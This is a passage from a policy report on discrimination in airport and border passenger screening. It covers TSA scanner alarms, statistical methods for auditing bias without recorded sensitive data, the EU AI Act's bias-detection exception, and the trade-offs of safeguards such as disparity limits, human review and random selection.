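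The closest thing to a measurement comes from GAO's testimony to Congress in October 2023. The TSA told GAO that it had finished installing the update at about 340 airports in June 2023. It had collected data at 20 of them in May and June during an annual resource-planning exercise. Preliminary results showed that officers patted down 25% to 27% of passengers who used the updated machines, compared with about 52% in the 2022 exercise.

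This is a large improvement, and it is consistent with the forecast, because so few passengers carry a weapon that nearly all alarms must be false. But the pat-down rate depends on how officers respond to alarms as well as on how often false alarms occur, and the TSA had also changed how officers respond. From May 2022 until an airport received the new software, officers there could use less invasive checks on some passengers who triggered an alarm in a sensitive area. If staff collected the 2022 data after this change, the change had already lowered the old rate, and the software's effect may be larger than the measured improvement. GAO did not say in its testimony whether the two exercises covered the same airports.

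The update was meant to do more than remove the buttons. TSA (2022) said it would increase accuracy and efficiency as well as advance civil rights, and received $18.6 million to develop, test and install it. Officials told GAO it would also detect more threats. Most of the decline in pat-downs may therefore have come from better recognition of ordinary clothing and bodies. The published figures cannot show how much came from removing sex as an input.

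They also don't show what happened to transgender passengers, because the TSA gave GAO no rates by group. The overall rate is almost no help, since it can fall sharply while theirs stays the same. If transgender passengers were 1% of the total and officers patted down 90% of them both before and after the update, the overall rate could still fall from 52% to 26%. Transgender passengers would then have gone from being 1.7 times as likely as others to be patted down to about 3.5 times as likely. The real result was probably better than this, because the update removed one known cause of their alarms, but the available data would look the same either way.

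According to the TSA's website in January 2025, passengers could still ask for a pat-down by an officer of the gender they identified with. That month President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, so this option may no longer exist. The order concerned how agencies define sex and is not evidence about how the scanners perform.

### Hair, headwear and disability

The same scanners also cause problems for passengers whose protected attributes the software never received, such as people in religious headwear. The officers GAO interviewed for its 2022 report said the machines could not adequately screen heavy braids and some other hairstyles, which led to extra checks for some passengers, including Black women.

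Advocacy groups had described the same problems to Congress in June 2019. A representative of the Sikh Coalition testified that a turban virtually guaranteed a Sikh passenger additional screening. The witness argued that when other travellers repeatedly see this happen at a supposedly neutral machine, it reinforces the stereotype that Sikhs, Muslims, Arabs and Hindus are dangerous. A representative of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund testified that officers often patted down Black women's natural or braided hair because the scanner could not distinguish it from contraband.

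These accounts do not measure how often the alarms occur. GAO chose its four airports partly by the number of complaints, and the seven organisations it interviewed represent people with grievances. Still, the officers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and they described much the same alarms as the campaigners.

A ban on sensitive data could not solve this problem, because the scanner has no field for race or religion to delete. It measures the body and whatever covers it, and thick hair or layers of cloth can look like a concealed object. The TSA can argue that a turban or heavy braids could hide a weapon, so an officer has to resolve the alarm. But this justifies the pat-down only while the machine cannot distinguish hair or cloth from a concealed object. If better software could, the agency would have a much weaker case for keeping the old version.

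The agency's guidance on unlawful profiling prohibits staff from treating passengers differently based on characteristics that include hair style, clothing and religious articles. An officer would break that rule by selecting passengers because they wear braids, but follows procedure when patting down the same passengers after an alarm.

Changing the algorithm does not help disabled passengers who cannot use the scanner, which requires people to stand with their arms above their heads. TSA officials said that passengers who cannot hold that position use a walk-through metal detector instead. But groups representing disabled people said that wheelchair users who could not use the scanner had to have a pat-down, and sometimes waited a long time for an officer of the same sex.

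The published results don't show whether the 2023 update reduced alarms on hair or headwear. A general improvement in accuracy could have reduced them, but it could also have mainly cleared passengers whose bodies and clothing were already closest to the software's expected patterns. The TSA's classified standards set a maximum false alarm rate for each technology, but a machine can meet an overall maximum while alarming on most passengers in a small group.

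GAO recommended in 2022 that the TSA collect data on which passengers it refers for additional screening, and assess whether its referral practices comply with its policies against discrimination. The department accepted both recommendations. The TSA then designed a form to record how long each passenger's screening took, the cause of any extra checks, and whether the passenger used a wheelchair. If officers enter the cause in enough detail, analysts could count alarms on headwear or hair. But the form, as officials described it, has no entry for race, religion or gender identity, so analysts could not use it to measure how often each group faces a pat-down.

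The TSA expected to finish collecting these data by 29 September 2023. GAO had received none by 16 October, three days before it testified, and both recommendations remained open.

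## Can discrimination be measured if the sensitive data may not be held?

To compare how often a system selects different groups, someone has to know which passengers belong to each group. A ban on holding sensitive data prevents the agency from knowing this, and Canada's border agency could not test itself for racial discrimination even under a much narrower ban. American lenders face the same conflict. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, but credit card and car loan companies may not require applicants to state their race. Regulators and statisticians have therefore developed ways to measure disparities without recorded attributes, and most of these methods could be adapted to passengers.

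### Guessing who belongs to which group

The American consumer finance regulator has estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Census data show how common each surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live. A formula called Bayes's rule combines the two into a probability that a borrower belongs to each group, assuming that surname and address are unrelated within each group. The regulator used this method to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

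A border agency has passengers' names and often their addresses, and the ETIAS application form includes place of birth. But census tables cover a country's residents, so using them to classify foreign visitors by surname may produce errors. Birthplace misses the children of immigrants and is a weak indicator of religion.

Classification errors can shrink a measured gap. Suppose a system selects 6% of the 10,000 passengers in group A and 1% of the 90,000 others. An auditor who classifies passengers by name correctly identifies 70% of group A, but also puts 5% of the others in it. If these errors are unrelated to who was selected, the auditor will see this:

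| | Classified as group A | Classified as others |
|---|---|---|
| True members of group A | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Other passengers | 4,500 | 85,500 |
| Selected | 465 | 1,035 |
| Measured selection rate | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The true gap is 5 percentage points, but the auditor measures 2.9. Members of group A are six times as likely as others to be selected, but appear only about three and a half times as likely.

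Errors can also inflate the gap if the system relies on the same data as the auditor. Suppose the screening rule uses names, and selects 8% of the passengers classified as group A and 0.5% of the rest. The auditor measures a gap of 7.5 points. The true gap is only 4.9 points, because some members of group A are not classified as such and are selected at the lower rate, while some other passengers are wrongly classified as group A and are selected at the higher rate.

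Chen and colleagues give a starker example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The advantaged group makes up 70 of the people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rate is 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. A regulator who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

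They propose counting each person fractionally instead, so someone with a 60% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.6 of a member. This gives the right answer if, among people with the same name or address, group membership makes no further difference to the outcome. It would correct the estimate in the example where the rule uses names. But in the table's example it would give a gap of 1.9 points, even further from the truth than the auditor's first estimate. An auditor who does not know how the system selects people cannot tell which case applies.

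A better formula cannot fully solve this problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that a disparity generally cannot be determined from proxies alone. The figures in the table fit any selection rate for group A from 0% to 15%, because none or all of the 1,500 selected passengers could belong to group A. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor needs other evidence to rule them out.

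### Linking records and asking passengers

A national statistics office can provide recorded data on people's backgrounds instead of guesses, as it did when auditors examined the Dutch student-grant checks. The agency sends the office a list of everyone it screened, marking those it selected. The office matches the list to its own register and returns only totals for each group, so the agency never learns any individual's background.

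This works well for residents, but a statistics office has no record of most tourists. It may also lack the relevant attribute, since a register that shows where people's parents were born may not show their religion. In the EU, a unit would have to send its list within six months, before it deletes the records of most unselected passengers. The office must also withhold totals for very small groups, because if only one passenger on a flight belongs to a minority, a total for that group reveals whether the system selected that person.

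Where no such register exists, researchers can ask passengers for their sensitive data. American law allows lenders to ask applicants for such data if answering is voluntary and the lenders use the answers only to check compliance. But people who refuse may differ from those who answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that some job applicants withhold their gender because they fear discrimination. Passengers whom officers have just searched have a similar reason to withhold their religion.

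Suppose the system selects 6% of a group, and 30% of the selected members answer the survey, compared with 60% of the others. The survey will show a selection rate of 3.1%. Researchers could reduce this bias by handing out forms during the flight, before passengers know whether an officer will stop them. They would also need a large sample. If a system selects 0.5% of passengers, 10,000 answers will include about 50 selected people, and perhaps five from a group that makes up a tenth of travellers.

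### Test bookings and synthetic passengers

Auditors can measure discrimination without real passengers' sensitive data by creating matched pairs of test bookings. The bookings in a pair might have the same route, payment method and baggage, but only one has a name common among Muslims. If the system selects only that booking, the name made the difference.

Outsiders can hardly run such a test at an airport, because the name on a ticket must match a real passport and the agency does not tell passengers why it stopped them. They would also need about 4,700 bookings of each kind to reliably detect a difference between selection rates of 0.5% and 1%. An official auditor with a copy of the software could run that many bookings through it in minutes. But a test of the software alone would miss any bias in officers' review of the matches.

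Matching also hides the effect of proxies. In the earlier example of a rule that selects late bookers on a particular route, members of group A were 12 times as likely as others to be selected. Two test passengers with matching bookings would get the same result whichever groups they belonged to. The auditor would find no discrimination, because the disparity arises from group A booking late on that route more often, and matching removes that difference.

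Developers can generate synthetic passengers whose routes, travel agencies and booking habits vary by group as they do in reality, then run the real rules on them and compare selection rates. The comparison is accurate only if the assumed differences between groups are. If developers assume that 60% of group A flies the route when the true figure is 20%, they will greatly overstate the disparity, and they cannot check the figure against bookings that don't record ethnicity. Synthetic passengers are more useful for comparing two versions of a rule, or for finding rules that would be harmful under any plausible assumptions.

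### What hit rates can and cannot reveal

The hit-rate test needs much less data than a comparison of selection rates, because auditors need group data only for the people officers searched. Suppose officers search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how this reasoning can fail. In its example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police can tell which drivers have the higher chance, and they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, although police apply the same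 threshold to both. The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, so it depends on how far their chances exceed the threshold, whereas discrimination, in the sense of a double standard, means applying different thresholds to different groups.

The same flaw can hide a double standard. Suppose officers search members of one group only if their chance of carrying contraband is at least 20%, and everyone they search has a chance of exactly 20%. They search members of a second group if the chance is at least 5%, and half of those they search have a chance of 5% and the other half 35%. The hit rate is 20% in both groups, even though officers need far less evidence to search someone from the second.

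*Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* (Persico and Todd, 2005) defends the test for airports, even where searches miss some contraband. The defence rests on an economic model in which people weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search. If one group's hit rate were higher, officers would search that group more, which would deter its members until the hit rates became equal. The model assumes that people know how likely officers are to search them, as critics of an earlier version pointed out. Airline passengers are unlikely to know this, since agencies keep their criteria secret.

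A more practical improvement is to combine hit rates with selection rates. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that if officers search one group more often and find contraband on its members less often, they must be using a lower threshold for that group. The proof assumes that as estimated risk rises, the group's share of the people at each level of risk either keeps rising or keeps falling. This is likely when officers find it about equally hard to tell the innocent from the guilty in each group. The condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops in California and found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

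When the condition fails, even the combined test can identify the wrong group as the target of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues describe a case in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. If risk varies much more widely in the second group, these rates can arise when police search the first group at a risk threshold of 30% and the second at 25%, which discriminates against the second group. Yet both the search rates and the hit rates suggest discrimination against the first.

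When applied to the US Customs figures for 1998, the combined test suggests that officers used a lower threshold for X-raying Black women than for white women, but also a lower threshold for strip-searching white men than for Black men. Nobody has checked whether the condition held in either case.

These tests also detect only double standards. A rule that selects everyone on a certain route may apply the same threshold to all passengers and still select mostly people from one ethnic group, which could be indirect discrimination. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which American lenders ignored good evidence of individual applicants' creditworthiness, which gave them an excuse to reject minorities. An agency could produce a similar result by looking only at the route and ignoring details that would clear most of the passengers.

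### Why some passengers should be chosen at random

Some of these problems become easier if a computer picks a small share of passengers at random and officers search them as thoroughly as those the system selects. The results show how common an offence is in each group, including among people the system would not have selected.

Suppose a rule has a hit rate of 5% in both group A and group B. If random searches find contraband on 0.5% of passengers in each group, the rule is ten times better than chance for both. But if they find it on 5% of group A and 0.5% of group B, the rule is no better than chance for group A, and innocent members of that group still bear the burden of it. Hit rates alone don't distinguish the two cases.

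NSIRA adds that a baseline would protect Canada's border agency against confirmation bias, because a few memorable seizures can reinforce a stereotype without reflecting a trend. The agency already makes random referrals, so it could start by recording their results.

Random searches also reduce the amount of sensitive data an auditor needs. Researchers could ask a few thousand passengers in the random sample and a few thousand selected by the system about their ethnicity, instead of recording it for millions. Comparing each ethnic group's share of the two samples would show which groups the system selects disproportionately often.

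The method works only for fairly common offences. If 1% of passengers carry contraband, 1,000 random searches will find about ten, though the number could easily be five or fifteen by chance. If one passenger in 100,000 is a terrorist, officers would need about a million random searches to find ten. For terrorism, a random sample can still show how the burden of selection falls on different groups, but not whether offending differs between them. Random searches also burden innocent people, though evenly.

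### Who should hold the data?

NSIRA recommended that the Canadian agency collect data on passengers' demographic groups, on discrimination complaints connected with targeting, and on a baseline group for comparison. It wanted a unit separate from the targeting centre to collect and analyse depersonalised demographic data. It did not want the officers who choose passengers to see this data, because that might increase the risk of discrimination. On this view, the agency is sensible to remove health data from its targeting system, but this is no reason to stop other units from studying the system's effects.

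The targeting centre could give each passenger a random code and send the separate unit the code and the results of the screening and any search. The unit would attach the passenger's group, calculate the rates and return only totals. A ban on holding sensitive data does not distinguish between using them to choose whom to search and using them to check whether those choices were fair, but this arrangement would separate the two uses.

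Airlines do not send data on race or religion, and the proposal does not explain where the unit would get them. The unit would still need a survey, a statistics office or a method of guessing. Removing names also does not make records anonymous. Someone who knows a colleague's age group and the day they flew from Nairobi to Toronto might find their record. The unit would therefore need to store dates and routes in broad categories, which would make disparities on particular flights harder to find.

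NSIRA points to Britain's Public Sector Equality Duty as a possible model. The duty requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups and to obtain the relevant information if they lack it. Such a duty matters because an agency that is merely allowed to measure discrimination has little incentive to do so.

### The EU's exception for detecting bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them or have them developed) to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which covers more organisations.

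The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as National Law Review reported. Parliament also sought stricter conditions, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text, in force since 27 July 2026, keeps the strict necessity requirement. A separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation was still going through the legislative process that month.

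The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and systems that are not high-risk. Anyone who relies on it must meet all these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
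- No other party receives or sees the sensitive data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

These conditions would permit a short audit more easily than permanent monitoring. To check a year later whether a correction had lasted, an agency would probably have to collect new data. The ban on sharing could also stop an agency from giving sensitive data to an outside auditor. It might still allow the Dutch method, in which the statistics office already holds the sensitive data and returns only anonymous totals.

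The law expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, or for anyone to look for it in systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have this duty, but the amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses relevant here. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the Act does not define how developers should search for bias, so even a provider that complies might choose a test that misses the disparity.

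#### Does it reach police PNR units?

The law suggests that police can use the exception. Article 4a refers to the EU's data protection directive for police, and the preamble explains how the exception satisfies that directive's rules on sensitive data. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to its text in the AGORA database of AI laws. This exclusion should not normally cover PNR units' systems, because the units also look for drug traffickers and other serious criminals.

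A more basic obstacle is that many screening rules may not count as AI. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act and its exception would probably not cover a rule that flags cash payment and a late booking. A statistical model with fixed weights would probably count as AI, but the Court of Justice's judgment may not allow units to use one at all.

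Even then, the PNR Directive requires units to delete booking data that reveal ethnicity or religion, and the amendment did not change that directive. A unit therefore probably cannot keep meal requests to test its rules. It could argue that the newer law makes an exception for bias detection, but a passenger would seem to have the stronger argument that the PNR Directive's stricter rule was written for exactly these data and has no such exception. The unit may have more freedom to use information from a separate voluntary survey, because the deletion rule applies only to PNR data.

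Units could compare selection rates by nationality, sex and age now without an exception, because these are not sensitive data under the directive. The results would not show whether a rule disadvantages a religious minority, but they would help identify which rules to examine first.

#### Does it reach ETIAS?

The exception also refers to the data protection rules for EU bodies, and such bodies run the central part of ETIAS. The AI Act treats systems that assess the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU as high-risk, so ETIAS would be high-risk if its screening software counts as AI. Whether it does is uncertain, for the same reason as with PNR rules.

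The Act also sets a special deadline for certain large databases, including ETIAS. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of those databases that are in use before 2 August 2027 need not comply until 31 December 2030. The launch of ETIAS has been postponed indefinitely, so it is unclear whether its software will qualify for the later date. Even with permission to process sensitive data, auditors would need another source for it, because the application form does not ask for ethnicity or religion.

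### The privacy objection

Opponents of collecting such data have good reasons. A border agency that recorded travellers' religion would hold the kind of file these bans exist to prevent. A leak could expose people to violence or persecution at home. A later government could change the law and use a file made for auditing to decide whom to search. Travellers may also suspect that officers will use their answers against them, and those with the most to fear would be the least likely to answer, which would make the audit's results less accurate.

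Agencies can already guess passengers' religion or ethnicity from their names, routes and travelling companions, but a recorded answer is more reliable than a guess and would do more harm if it leaked. The stronger argument for collecting this data is that an audit does not need a permanent file on everyone. A sample of a few thousand passengers, held for a few months by a body that has no role in searches, would limit both how many people are exposed and the opportunity for reuse.

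Researchers can also collect answers that reveal little about any individual, with a technique called randomised response. Each passenger secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they belong to a certain religion. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. If a share p of passengers belongs to the religion, the expected share of yes answers is:

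yes = p/2 + 1/4

If 30% answer yes, researchers can estimate that p is 10%. But only a quarter of the people who answered yes belong to the religion, so a leaked answer proves little about anyone. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so researchers in this example need about nine times as many answers to match it. Passengers must also trust the method enough to follow it.

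None of these methods prevents misuse of the totals. If an audit found that members of one group carried contraband more often than others, officials could cite that finding to justify searching everyone in the group more, including the great majority who carry nothing.

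## Which other safeguards could reduce discrimination, and at what cost?

A ban on sensitive data is worth keeping even if outcomes remain unequal, because it stops an agency from openly targeting a group. An analyst who can't use religion can try to select the same people by route or by a list of names, but these substitutes are usually less exact. In the earlier example of late bookers, replacing group membership with a route spared 800 of the 2,000 members the original rule would have selected. NSIRA found that Canadian analysts often used nationality and sex directly where the rules let them.

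A ban is also easy to check, because an auditor can send test bookings without knowing any real passenger's ethnicity. Checking most of the other safeguards requires statistics or difficult judgements. Once the agency has deleted the data, nobody can leak them and no later government can reuse them.

A ban also has moral value because it commits the state not to treat a person's faith or ethnicity as grounds for suspicion. This matters to people who would object to a religious screening rule even if it were accurate. An officer can cite the ban to refuse an instruction to break it, and a passenger can rely on it without statistical evidence of discrimination.

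A ban on sensitive data can prevent auditors from measuring disparities and developers from correcting misleading data. It also leaves proxies in use, so it needs other safeguards as well.

### Current evidence for every indicator

A ban covers only the characteristics on its list, whereas a duty to justify each indicator covers everything an analyst puts in a rule, including nationality and possible proxies. Under this duty, the agency must cite recent facts that link each indicator to the offence, or remove the indicator.

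The evidence should show that adding the condition to the rest of the rule makes searches more likely to find contraband. Suppose a rule selects late bookers of one nationality on a certain route, and searches of these passengers find contraband 4% of the time. If searches of other late bookers on the route also find contraband 4% of the time, including nationality doesn't improve the rule. The agency could then choose the same number of people at random from all the late bookers on the route. It would find as much contraband and spread the searches across nationalities.

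Basing searches on better evidence may reduce the burden on minorities without making enforcement much less effective. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* analyses police data in which officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. Frisking only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon would have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of minorities. The changes at US Customs and the results of Canada's one well-documented scenario also support this conclusion, though neither is strong evidence.

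An agency needs about 2,300 searches of people who meet the condition and 2,300 of people who don't to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 2% from one of 1%. Gathering that evidence could take years on a small route, and smugglers may have changed their methods by then. A strict duty would also delay the response to a new threat. The agency could instead introduce a rule based on specific, documented intelligence and let it lapse after a few months unless the results support it. Searches will never find enough terrorists to test a rule this way, so the justification for a terrorism rule has to come from intelligence about particular people or methods.

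Requiring evidence for each indicator removes inequality that serves no purpose, but leaves any that comes from accurate predictions. Even a well-supported indicator can mostly flag people from one group.

### Testing all the rules together

Officials who review one rule at a time may miss the rules' combined effect, as in the earlier example of 20 scenarios that all select men of the same nationality. To measure this effect, an agency can run every active rule on the same month of past bookings, count each passenger who matches at least one, and compare the results across groups. It can then switch rules off and repeat the count to see which ones cause any difference.

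Overlapping rules complicate this second step. If two rules select the same 1,000 men, switching off only one changes nothing, so a reviewer who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are harmless. The reviewer has to switch off both at once to see their combined effect.

The test should also measure how often the same person is selected over several journeys. Suppose a system selects 6% of one group and 1% of another on each trip. If selections are independent, someone who takes ten trips a year has a 46% chance of being selected at least once in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. In practice, a person's name or usual route may trigger the same rule every time. Fewer people would then be selected, but they would face checks on almost every trip.

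The test should also cover watchlists. ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation system, will check applications against a watchlist as well as its screening rules. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), the list covers people whom the authorities suspect of having committed a terrorist or other serious offence, and people whom they have reasonable grounds to believe will commit one. If police forces list members of one community more readily than other people, the system will still treat that community unequally, even if its screening rules are balanced.

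Testing is not enough unless agencies must also act on the results. Canada's border agency had studied the combined effect of its national-security scenarios for years, yet the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) still found that they concentrated on one passenger profile.

The computing costs little, but the agency needs the bookings of passengers whom no rule selected. EU units must usually delete these bookings after six months. Someone must also decide how large a difference is acceptable.

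### Limits on gaps between groups

A law could set a numerical limit on disparities between groups, for example by forbidding an agency to select one group at more than twice the rate of another without a documented justification. Such a limit applies directly to outcomes, unlike a ban on inputs, but lawmakers must choose which outcome to equalise.

Equal selection rates and equal hit rates generally conflict when offending differs between groups. For any group, let *b* be the share of its members who are offenders and *c* the share of those offenders whom the system catches. Let *s* be the selection rate and *h* the hit rate. Both *sh* and *bc* give the share of the whole group who are offenders the system catches, so:

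sh = bc

If *s* and *h* are the same in two groups, the product *bc* must be the same too. If offending is twice as common in group A as in group B, the system can equalise *s* and *h* only by catching half as large a share of A's offenders as of B's. A system that selects the riskiest passengers first will not normally do this.

The table shows the conflict for two groups of 10,000 passengers. In group A, 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, compared with 500 in group B. Everyone else has a 1% chance, and officers can search 1,500 people.

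| | Group A, riskiest first | Group B, riskiest first | Group A, equal selection | Group B, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Hit rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Expected offenders found | 100 | 50 | 75 | 52.5 |
| Expected innocent people searched | 900 | 450 | 675 | 697.5 |

Selecting both groups at the same rate spares 225 innocent people in group A a search, but officers search about 248 more innocent people in group B and find 15% fewer offenders overall. Requiring equal false positive rates would have almost the same effect, because most people searched are innocent.

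The arithmetic cannot settle whether selection should be equal. Supporters can argue that an innocent person should not face more searches because other members of their group offend more often. Opponents can reply that the extra people searched in group B are also innocent, and that officers have weaker evidence against them.

The loss from a limit also depends on whether the risk estimates are right. If the 1,000 passengers in group A looked risky only because of biased records, and their true risk was 1%, moving 250 searches to group B would lose nothing. A limit therefore causes the smallest loss where the records are most misleading, which is a reason to make the agency justify any large gap with reliable data.

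Applying the limit by setting a higher threshold for group A requires data on who belongs to that group. A ban on sensitive data prevents this if the groups are ethnic or religious. Separate thresholds also mean that the software will treat some passengers with identical bookings differently, which a court might consider direct discrimination against group B.

### Using the attribute in training but not in operation

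Developers can avoid different thresholds by using the protected attribute only when they choose a model's weights. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. They can add a penalty for the difference between the groups' average scores and minimise this instead:

error + λ × gap²

Increasing λ, the strength of the penalty, narrows the gap between the groups' average scores but reduces accuracy. Suppose a score uses two uncorrelated features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. One measures how risky the route is and averages 0.5 higher in group A. The other measures how unusual the payment is and has the same average in both groups. Ordinary least-squares training gives the route 6 points per unit and the payment 4, so group A's average score is 3 points higher. In this simple case, the penalty divides the route's weight by 1 + λ × 0.5². With λ = 4, the route's weight falls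 from 6 to 3 and the gap falls to 1.5 points, while the payment's weight stays at 4.

The finished model never receives anyone's group, so passengers with identical bookings get identical scores. But the route now counts half as much for everybody, even if it does predict smuggling. The change also helps people outside group A who fly the route, and does little for members of group A whom the system selects for other reasons.

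Evidence from other fields is mixed. In the census study by Cornacchia and colleagues, two of three methods that used gender during training initially produced much larger gaps than any ordinary model. Developers would have to test such a method on passengers and retrain the model as travel patterns change. Testing requires a representative sample of passengers whose protected attribute is known, and in the EU, the law on booking data might not allow developers to hold one.

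Handwritten rules have no training stage, but analysts can test several draft rules on the sample and, if two find about as many offenders, choose the one that selects people from each group at more similar rates.

### Human review

An officer can consider an innocent explanation that no analyst anticipated. For example, cash payment and heavy luggage look less suspicious once the officer learns that the passenger is moving abroad for work. Reviewers in Canada and Europe clear more than four fifths of matches, so they spare many people a search.

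Review by officers may still widen the relative difference between groups. In the earlier example of a million passengers, the software was six times as likely to match an innocent member of group A as an innocent member of group B. If officers cleared 80% of the 2,000 false matches in group A and 90% of the 3,000 in group B, 400 and 300 people would remain flagged. Review would have cleared 4,300 innocent people, but an innocent member of group A would be 12 times as likely to remain flagged as an innocent member of group B.

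An agency can test its reviewers by secretly adding the files of randomly chosen passengers to the queue and measuring how often officers approve a search of someone the software never flagged. A high rate would suggest that officers defer to the software. Comparing how often they clear passengers from each group among these random files would also help reveal bias in the review itself.

Hiding names and nationalities during a first review could reduce bias, but an officer may need those details to recognise that a passenger merely shares a name with someone on a watchlist. Reviewing 5,000 matches at 20 minutes each would also take nearly 1,700 hours, and officers may search databases and social media, intruding on the privacy of people who turn out to be innocent.

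### Random selection

Random selection gives every passenger the same chance of being searched. It gives auditors a baseline and can also replace some targeted searches. For example, a system might search 1,500 of 100,000 passengers, selecting 6% of the 10,000 in group A and 1% of the rest. If the agency instead selects half of those 1,500 at random and halves the number it targets in each group, the search rates become about 3.75% and 1.25%. Members of group A are then about three times as likely as others to be searched, down from six times.

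Choosing some people at random means catching fewer offenders. If targeted searches succeed 5% of the time and random ones 0.5%, the expected number of finds falls from 75 to 41. Choosing only a tenth of the people at random would preserve about 68 finds but leave the ratio above five, so a random share small enough to preserve most finds is useful mainly for measurement.

#### How closely should checks follow risk?

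An agency can also keep random selection but give riskier people a higher chance of being checked. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (William Press, 2009) shows that, under certain assumptions, making that chance proportional to risk is no better than ignoring risk altogether. Under a proportional system, someone 100 times as risky is 100 times as likely to be checked.

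Press, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, considers a population of N people that contains one offender. The agency knows the probability pᵢ that person i is the offender, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each check picks one person at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. The agency does not use its record of past checks, so it may pick the same innocent person many times.

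If person i is the offender, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to find them, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives:

expected checks = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

The agency wants to minimise this sum, but the qᵢ must add up to 1, so it can check one person more often only by checking someone else less. A small increase in qᵢ reduces the sum at a rate of pᵢ / qᵢ². At the minimum, this rate must be the same for everyone, or the agency could gain by shifting some probability from one person to another. Therefore pᵢ / qᵢ² is constant, and:

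qᵢ = √pᵢ / Σ √pⱼ

The best selection probability for each person is proportional to the square root of their estimated risk, so someone judged 100 times as risky should be checked ten times as often. The expected number of checks is then (Σ √pᵢ)², where pᵢ is person i's estimated risk.

Checking people in proportion to their risk takes as many checks, on average, as giving everyone the same chance of being checked. If everyone has the same chance, each qᵢ is 1/N and the expected number of checks is N. If the chances are proportional to risk, each term pᵢ / qᵢ is 1, and the N terms also add up to N. The agency finds a high-risk offender sooner, but it repeats so many checks on innocent high-risk people that it takes much longer to find a low-risk offender.

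The table applies the formulas to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are each 100 times as risky as any of the others.

| Method | Share of checks on the 100 high-risk people | Average checks on each innocent high-risk person | Expected checks to find the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to risk | 50% | 50 | 10,000 |
| Square root of risk | 9% | 5.5 | 5,970 |

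This weaker profiling reduces the number of checks by 40% in this case, although Discover described its benefit as slight. The reduction depends on how unevenly risk is distributed.

If the agency worked through a list of everyone, checking each person once and starting with the riskiest, it would need even fewer checks, about 2,540 on average. Press calls this the "authoritarian" strategy and assumes the agency can't use it, for example because it can sample only the people who happen to reach a checkpoint.

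Checks can also miss an offender. If a check on person i succeeds with probability dᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ / dᵢ), by the same derivation. When two people are equally risky, the agency should therefore do more checks on the one whose offence it is more likely to miss. In Press's calculations, missed detections brought the performance of the square-root method closer to that of the best possible list, because even an agency with a list must recheck people if checks can fail.

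#### Does the result apply to airports?

The method's assumptions fit a long search for someone who keeps passing through checkpoints. Press's result does not cover a terrorist who intends to take only one flight. In that case, an agency with a fixed number of checks and no repeats has the best chance of catching the terrorist before the flight if it checks the people with the highest estimated risk.

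Border agencies also keep records, so they can avoid some of the repeat checks that make proportional selection inefficient. But a passenger cleared in May could still carry something illegal in June, so an agency can't stop checking people just because it has cleared them once. Offenders may also adapt by recruiting people who look low-risk.

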